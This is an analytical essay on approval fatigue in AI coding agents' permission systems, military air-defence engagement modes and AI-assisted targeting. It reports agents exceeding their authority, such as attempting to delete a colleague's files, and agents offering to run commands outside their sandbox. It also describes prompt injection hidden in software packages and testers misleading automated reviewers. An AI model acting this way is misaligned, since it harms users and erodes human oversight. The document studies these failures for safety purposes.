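These percentages do not show how often harm occurs in each mode, because they cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 of them involved serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions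 run longer.

Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Allow-rules still apply in Manual mode, and many users have broad ones, so the manual sessions may have included many actions that nobody reviewed. Part of the gap could therefore exist because those rules are dangerous, rather than because users failed to read prompts. The comparison also covers only users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data.

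Anthropic nevertheless considered the evidence strong enough to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By November, it had extended this default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use its settings for protecting health data. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

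### When the user never said what was off limits

Independent tests have found much higher error rates on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting leftover files, and compared Claude Code's actions on them with an answer key. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves some limits unstated, such as which files the agent must not touch.

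In April 2026, 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority got through. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the actions the reviewer did see, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult and do not think their results contradict Anthropic's much lower rates for everyday work.

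In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Test | Bad actions in the test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach by staff agents | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
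| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 31% |

In the ambiguous tasks, the reviewers blocked bad actions about as often as harmless ones, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers were also inconsistent. In three runs on the same 24 bad actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

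The main problem was missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments. According to the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the request did not include this restriction. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. When the researchers added the restriction, the reviewer blocked the same action.

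Of the 143 bad actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. Once the researchers added the missing limits, the share of bad actions that got through in these tasks fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer harmless actions. Switching to a more powerful model gave no such improvement.

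Codex's remaining errors include actions that its reviewer approved despite rating them as poorly authorized. The reviewer rates both how clearly the user has authorized an action and how much damage the action could do. With the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits in place, they proposed no actions outside them in 384 attempts. But the researchers had taken the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users would have to know in advance what to rule out, and the participants in Yan's experiment who wrote their own rules mostly put off that decision.

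Wang and colleagues argue that people remain essential because only the user knows what the user wants. A developer who reads a prompt to delete a colleague's files may recognize the colleague's name and refuse, using knowledge that no reviewer has. That knowledge doesn't help if the developer clicks without reading. The best argument for keeping a person involved therefore depends on the user's attention, which approval fatigue reduces.

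### Limiting what an agent can reach

A *sandbox* limits what a program can do, regardless of what anyone has approved. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex normally runs without network access and can usually touch only the current project. Under these limits, a script allowed by a broad Python rule could still delete the project, but it could not wipe the home folder or send a password to a website unless the rule also let commands run outside the sandbox.

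Codex asks for approval only when an action would go beyond the sandbox. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate agent decides whether to approve those actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those 7, so it stopped for the user only 3 times.

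In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach, while Codex's reviewer stopped only 7% of bad actions in AmPermBench. Requests with unstated limits probably explain much of that difference. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

Sandboxes create prompts too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found reports of sandboxes that prevented agents from running tests or building software. Some agents then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, and a user who gets enough of these offers may turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that closely matches the work avoids this problem, but Anthropic notes that someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

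The programmer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 by arguing for tighter limits of this kind. He agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous test commands. He is more concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should download some files with a tool that secretly steals data. The command would look like a normal part of the job, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

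Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to make 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode also succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves were responsible for nearly all of the resistance. The test therefore shows little about how well the reviewer would do if an attack fooled the agent. Willison wants more independent confirmation and, until then, would keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

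A system can also make actions reversible. The file-damage study introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, so the user reviews one set of results instead of approving each command. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, because disclosing a secret can't be undone.

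### When approvals become preferences

Software could also learn from a person's past decisions and answer new requests on their behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. They then built a model that predicted these decisions with 85.1% accuracy. The model's accuracy was 66.9% with no history from the person, and answers to one to four earlier tasks improved that by 10.8%.

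A model can accurately predict someone's choice and still make a bad decision. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to share too much, and repeating the participants' mistakes would raise its accuracy score.

How strong the evidence an approval gives of what someone wants depends on their catch rate, the share of unwanted actions they refuse. If a person approves every action they want and has a catch rate of *c*, they are 1 / (1 − *c*) times as likely to approve a wanted action as an unwanted one. At a catch rate of 60%, they are 2.5 times as likely, so an approval is useful evidence. At 5%, they are only 1.05 times as likely. Forty approvals in a row add little if the person was not reading, because the same inattention explains all of them.

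If a system treats approval clicks as preferences, a moment of inattention can become a lasting instruction. The system can also apply an approval outside its original context. A developer who allows an agent to delete one branch has not necessarily agreed to lose the others. Once the system stops prompting for approval, the developer has fewer chances to correct it.

Anthropic's current rules for the reviewer are meant to avoid this. To clear a blocked action, a user's message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. But in the same product, one click on the "don't ask again" button can approve every similar command in future.

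Refusals may not last as long as permissions. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the reviewer looks for that instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. The instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space, whereas an allow-rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it. A user who wants a lasting prohibition has to write a separate rule.

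Per-action approval records who allowed each action, even if that person was not paying attention. With an automatic reviewer, the user chooses the task, the company that makes the agent writes most of the reviewer's rules, and an employer may choose the mode. If the reviewer allows a disastrous command, each of them contributed to the outcome, but nobody approved the command.

Users may also have barely agreed to this arrangement. Bypass mode asks them to accept responsibility, but someone who has never chosen a mode starts in auto mode and sees only a notice that it is on.

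## Does a weapon-release confirmation decay in the same way?

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether to shoot, and most crews rarely face a real target. After the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators mostly blamed misplaced trust and a lack of time or information. Drills may also have taught crews to fire out of habit, but there is little sign that repeated prompts had worn down their attention.

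### What the operator sees and presses

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and computers in a control station work out what it probably is. The operator sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system can also send a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer suggests an enemy, but it can also mean the equipment has failed.

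John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, offers a similar choice of modes.

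| Arrangement | Patriot | Aegis | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | No missile launches |
| Management by exception | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | The system fires |

An operator who overlooks an alert may therefore let a real missile through under management by consent, or let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft under management by exception. If the operator approves every alert without checking it, the two modes become equivalent.

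In automatic mode, the operator can do little to influence an engagement except stop it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the mode's apparent success changed the Army's view.

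*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It reports that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions, and several sailors would normally help identify a target even when Aegis could do so automatically.

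### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

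The Patriot crew had followed the rules, but much of what they relied on was wrong or missing. The system's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

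Reading the screen more carefully would probably not have helped, because the symbol and the missing IFF reply both pointed to a missile. Waiting might have helped, because the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

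It is not clear which mode the battery was in. The British report describes it as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, not firing automatically. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified target. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, would fit that mode. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, requiring the crew's consent did not protect the Tornado, because the crew had the same wrong information as the computer.

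### The American F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a confirmation step, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the error to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar searched for the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Nathan White.

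The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. In this version, two batteries and the command post each mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others seem more credible, and operators became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command post then ordered two missiles launched. The second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same equipment can make the same mistake.

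If Hawley is right, the new confirmation step failed even though people were paying attention to it. Commanders had added the step because they had become suspicious of the system. The tactical director gave a deliberate order but did not realize, or did not remember, that it would release a missile. The record of that order would look like an approval to fire, although the director had not decided to fire. Habituation does not explain this mistake, and a more noticeable alert would have prevented it only if it had also shown what "ready" would do.

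An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### How a rare error became a common one

Patriot misidentified very few of the friendly aircraft around it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of major combat. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in that time, or about one for every 20,000 flights.

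But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Any false alerts that crews correctly rejected would make the share of bad requests even higher. A crew that correctly believed the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could therefore still be wrong to conclude that a missile symbol almost certainly meant a missile.

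This differs from the prevalence effect because bad requests in Iraq were fairly common, although crews expected them to be rare. The Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but crews' training did not include the warnings. An Army inquiry described the culture as "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, and a crew could have learned it before seeing any live alerts. Training had also left operators less able to check the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and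 had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's, because trust in the system would have done less harm if the software had been better. It also implies a different remedy, because a more alert operator cannot make up for a wrong symbol without the time and information to check it.

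### Does the Navy's approach work better?

The Navy taught Aegis crews to expect equipment failures. A 1991 training manual quoted by CSET warns that IFF may malfunction and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to investigate a silent contact. But it also says the crew must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. A sceptical crew with only a minute to decide could therefore have made the same decision as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

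People can also contradict a machine that is right. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack. Stress and the expectation of an attack might explain why they contradicted the system, but automation bias cannot.

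Neither service's record shows which approach is safer, because accidents have been rare in both and the two systems have faced different threats in different places. The accidents do show that requiring a human decision can fail because people may accept a wrong display or misread a correct one.

### Few live shots, many drills

A developer may answer more permission prompts in an hour than a Patriot crew answers in a war. Up to 40 US Patriot units took part in the invasion of Iraq, and they carried out 11 engagements in total. If there were 40 units, at least 29 of them never fired. Approving a long list of targets proposed by a machine is a different job and involves far more repetition.

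If repetition affects air-defence crews, most of it must come from drills, false tracks and routine alerts. Drills could create a habit of firing. The Army's inquiry criticized Patriot training for "rote drills", and Hawley says completing these drills correctly became the main test of whether a crew was ready. If the missile symbol in a drill always stands for a missile, and the crew passes by firing quickly, the crew could learn to fire whenever the symbol appears.

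There is no direct evidence that habit caused either shooting. The battery that hit the Tornado checked for an IFF reply before firing, although that check could have been part of the drill. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 recurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as expected. This suggests that crews had learned fixed routines and struggled to adapt them.

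False tracks could habituate operators to missile alerts. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who has stopped noticing alerts would tend to authorize shots too slowly, so a real missile may get through. The 2003 crews made the opposite mistake by firing when they should have waited. Habituation better explains a shooting in automatic mode, where an operator who barely notices an alert may fail to stop the launch.

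A long quiet shift can also reduce attention. When General Michael Vane asked Hawley's organization to investigate the shootings, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing. Here attention fades from having too little to respond to, not from repetition. More practice alerts might restore a bored operator's vigilance but cause habituation.

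Some of the research on security warnings still applies. Vance and colleagues found that habituation spreads between messages that look alike, so an operator could get used to the missile symbol through exercises and false tracks that use it. Herley's argument that reading warnings often takes more effort than it saves applies less easily. A few seconds of an operator's time matter very little compared with an aircraft and its crew, but during an attack the operator may have no more time than that.

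### How to test for habituation in a crew

Researchers could look for habituation in a simulator by occasionally showing a friendly aircraft with a missile symbol. They would need to randomize when it appeared, and record whether operators questioned the symbol, how long they took and whether they fired. To help separate habituation from boredom, they could compare crews that had seen many false tracks with crews that had seen few in the same number of hours on watch.

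The researchers could then change one condition at a time. If habituation was the problem, a new symbol should make operators check more carefully for a while. If misplaced trust was the problem, telling operators how often the software mistakes aircraft for missiles should help even if the screen looks the same. Extra time should help crews that already know what to check but cannot finish within a minute. If performance improved only when crews practised with unfamiliar situations, their drills would be the problem. The study would also have to count missed missiles, since crews could shoot down fewer friendly aircraft by firing less often.

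The accident reports cannot replace this kind of experiment. They cover the crews that fired, but not those that saw a false track and correctly held fire. They also rarely record what an operator looked at in the seconds before a launch, so some loss of attention may have gone unnoticed.

### Why automatic engagement is attractive

After the second shooting, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission from an Air Force controller for each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect the delay would have had is unknown.

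The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system but still sees a need for automatic mode in a *saturation attack*, in which an enemy fires many missiles at once to overwhelm the defence. Suppose ten missiles arrive together and an operator has one minute. If each takes 20 seconds to check, the operator can check three. The other seven get through unless the operator approves firing at them without checking, which removes the protection that approval was meant to provide.

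Automatic mode would engage all ten in time, along with any friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for a missile. Switching to it may be sensible if most of the targets are real, but it is a much worse choice when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, as it was over Iraq. Developers often put a coding agent in bypass mode to save time, but they can usually let a prompt wait, which an air-defence crew may not be able to do.

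These modes are already in service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The group proposes certifying military AI systems before the government awards a contract, so that commanders know under what conditions a system is likely to fail.

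Recent fighting in the Red Sea shows the pressure on crews that still make the decision themselves. In December 2025, the US Navy published its investigation into the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had shot down an American F/A-18 a year earlier and narrowly missed another. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Houthi forces in Yemen had answered American air strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew then mistook the returning jets for incoming missiles. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

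The investigators held the captain responsible for deciding to fire. But the sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was faulty. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been failing. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the equipment was working. Automatic engagement might have been no safer, because it would have relied on the same faulty identification.

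Even this campaign involved much less repetition than an afternoon with a coding agent. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in the 14 months before the incident. The Navy says more than 30 of its warships eventually took part in the fighting, which averages out to about seven attacks per ship. The attacks were surely spread unevenly, and one attack can include several missiles. But Gettysburg had reached the Red Sea only days before the incident, so its crew had little time to get used to live attacks there.

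Some people had information that could have stopped the shots. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared before the official findings. By Eyer's account, one operator on the ship identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. He says someone on the aircraft carrier also radioed that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through.

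The strike group also used a form of management by exception that the Navy calls "command by negation". The ship's crew could act on their own judgement unless the admiral or the battle watch captain, the admiral's duty officer, overruled them. Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute.

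## What happens when people approve targets proposed by a machine?

Some armies use software that proposes far more targets than their staff could find on their own, and officers approve the proposals one after another. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving suspected militants in Gaza as targets for air strikes after checks of about 20 seconds. Their accounts suggest that commanders ordered these minimal checks. Habituation may also have contributed, but there is much less evidence for it.

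### A list instead of an alarm

An officer with a target list opens an entry, checks it, approves or rejects it and moves on to the next, perhaps dozens of times a day, whereas a Patriot crew may go a whole war without a real alert. The officer's work is more like supervising a coding agent, so the research on repeated prompts should apply to it more directly than to air defence.

The time pressure is also different, because a name on a list will usually still be there the next day. A long list means officers must repeat the same check many times, but the time they can spend on each check depends on how many officers share the work and how many strikes their commanders want.

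Commanders can also approve a list as a whole. If they check a sample, find it mostly right and tell officers to accept the rest, that is close to blanket approval, even if an officer still clicks on every entry.

### From nomination to strike

The fullest public account of such a process concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham investigated it for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. According to these officers, a strike on a low-ranking suspect involved five steps:

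1. Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the score that made someone a potential target.
2. An officer checked that the person was male.
3. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person came home, and the officer marked the house for bombing.
4. Other software estimated how many civilians were in the house. The army had set a limit in advance, which the officers put at 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking suspect.
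5. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours after the alert.

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft and weapons that the software recommends, and order the strike from the same screen. This account relies partly on public demonstrations and company documents, so it is better evidence of what the software allows than of what staff do in a war.

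People act at several points in both processes, but each approval covers only part of the decision.

| Human step | What the person confirms | What may go unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, checking the person | The suspect is male | Whether he belongs to an armed group |
| Lavender, marking the house | The tracking program has reported him at home | Whether he will still be there when the bomb falls |
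| Lavender, checking civilian harm | The estimate is within the limit | How many people are really inside |
| Maven, validating a label | The object looks like what the software says it is | Whether it is a lawful target |
| Maven, ordering the strike | The choice of target and weapon | The intelligence behind the choice |

### Twenty seconds per target

Lavender was at first only an aid to the army's analysts. According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were members of Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use and told officers to treat its output as an order, with no need to ask why it had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

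The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. The officer spent about that long on each target and reviewed dozens a day. B. reported adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. B. only had to check the target's sex, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman's name probably meant that Lavender had made a mistake.

This check could not catch most of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If Lavender wrongly marked 100 people and ten of them were women, an officer who performed the check perfectly would catch only those ten, and being more alert would not help the officer catch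 the other 90.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people Lavender had marked at its peak, about 3,700 of them did not belong to an armed group. The true number could have been quite different, because a sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 14%, and the army changed the system after staff took the sample. B. said the army lowered the score it required when targets ran short. Some of the broader settings brought in more police officers and civil defence workers.

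B. said superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at the staff to get them. Another officer recalled responding to a fall in the number of strikes by adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone. The army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on low-ranking suspects, so an officer who approved the wrong man would probably never find out.

### The Israeli military's account

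Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. In a reply to that newspaper, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it is not a list of people the army may attack.

The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions. It says commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and that they do this for each strike rather than by category. This contradicts the officers' description of a fixed limit for all low-ranking suspects.

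The two sides disagree less about whether a person was involved than about how closely that person examined the target. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male has examined the target, but only minimally. The IDF's reply describes what the rules require, but not how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected. Those two figures would help settle the dispute more than another description of the rules. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

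To examine a target independently, an analyst would also need information other than the data the machine used. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the records still link a phone to a militant who has given it away, an analyst could study them for an hour and reach the same wrong conclusion as Lavender.

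### What the testimony can establish

The six officers had first-hand experience of targeting, and several described the same shortcuts. Their testimony is good evidence that some approvals were nominal, at least in the first weeks of the war. But they spoke anonymously, and nobody has published the logs needed to tell how common 20-second approvals were.

B. says the short check became the protocol after staff concluded that Lavender was usually right. Growing trust could produce that change without any loss of attention, so the testimony does not show approval fatigue. Showing it would require evidence that officers examined their early targets more carefully than their later ones under the same rules.

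B. also knew how little the approval was worth, whereas a habituated officer would probably believe that the check was still a real one.

### How many targets, and how many people?

The United States has used Maven on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days.

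These averages do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Many officers can work at the same time, and staff could have approved some of the first day's targets long before the war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson notes that others may have been "dynamic" targets, which were moving or had not been chosen in advance. Staff would have had less time to check those.

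The best-known staffing figure comes from an exercise. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the goal was for the system and its users to help a commander with 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 soldiers sharing the decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each one, and a commander making them all alone would have 3.6 seconds.

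Maven has become faster since those exercises. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, but Manson explains in her interview with Bateman that they do not find targets in images.

Total processing time is a poor measure of how carefully people check targets, because a faster process can still leave the same time for judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, as saying that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. His figures are rough, and he has an obvious interest in the project's success. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would have included three minutes of analysis. Software that did all the gathering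 could cut the total to three minutes without reducing the time spent on analysis.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in a video on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. The number of targets struck had by then passed 5,500. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. His statement does not specify how much time people have to review a target or what they must read before deciding.

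Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate, but he did not say how long it is. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

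Responsibility for a target can also be split between armies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Manson says, American staff used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the locations to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a term meant to fall short of the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds. They could hardly have checked the American findings in that time, and the Americans had not formally approved a target.

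### Did anyone examine the target?

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor reports that American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organizations, but that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November. News reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

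Each of these explanations implies something different about the person who approved the strike. If an old record described the school as a military building, a reviewer could have read everything on the screen and still approved it. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, at least one person was paying attention. If people relied too much on AI, that suggests automation bias. Inside Story raises another possibility, that the system worked as intended and the United States accepted a high risk of killing civilians to hit an important military target.

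None of these explanations depends on approval fatigue. The strike came on the first day, before staff had spent weeks approving wartime targets, although planning and exercises could already have made the work routine.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The account does not include what the commander checked before giving the order. Repetition is unlikely to explain the decision, since it concerned a single vehicle in the middle of a raid.

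### The case for habituation

The clearest sign of a decline over time comes from a US Army artillery targeter whom Manson described to GZERO Media. He began as a sceptic, came to trust Maven, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. This change is consistent with approval fatigue.

This is a second-hand story about one person, though, and it has other possible explanations. He may have learned that Maven was usually right and decided checking was not worth the effort. He also had little information about why the system had flagged a target, so reading more carefully might not have told him much.

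One obvious success can also win over people who distrust a system. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounts how analysts in Somalia stopped using an early version of Maven because its labels flickered and it marked too many things. After a colleague helped them adjust it, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody else had seen, and even some of its sceptical supporters began to change their minds. Trust gained this way could reduce scrutiny without hundreds of repetitions.

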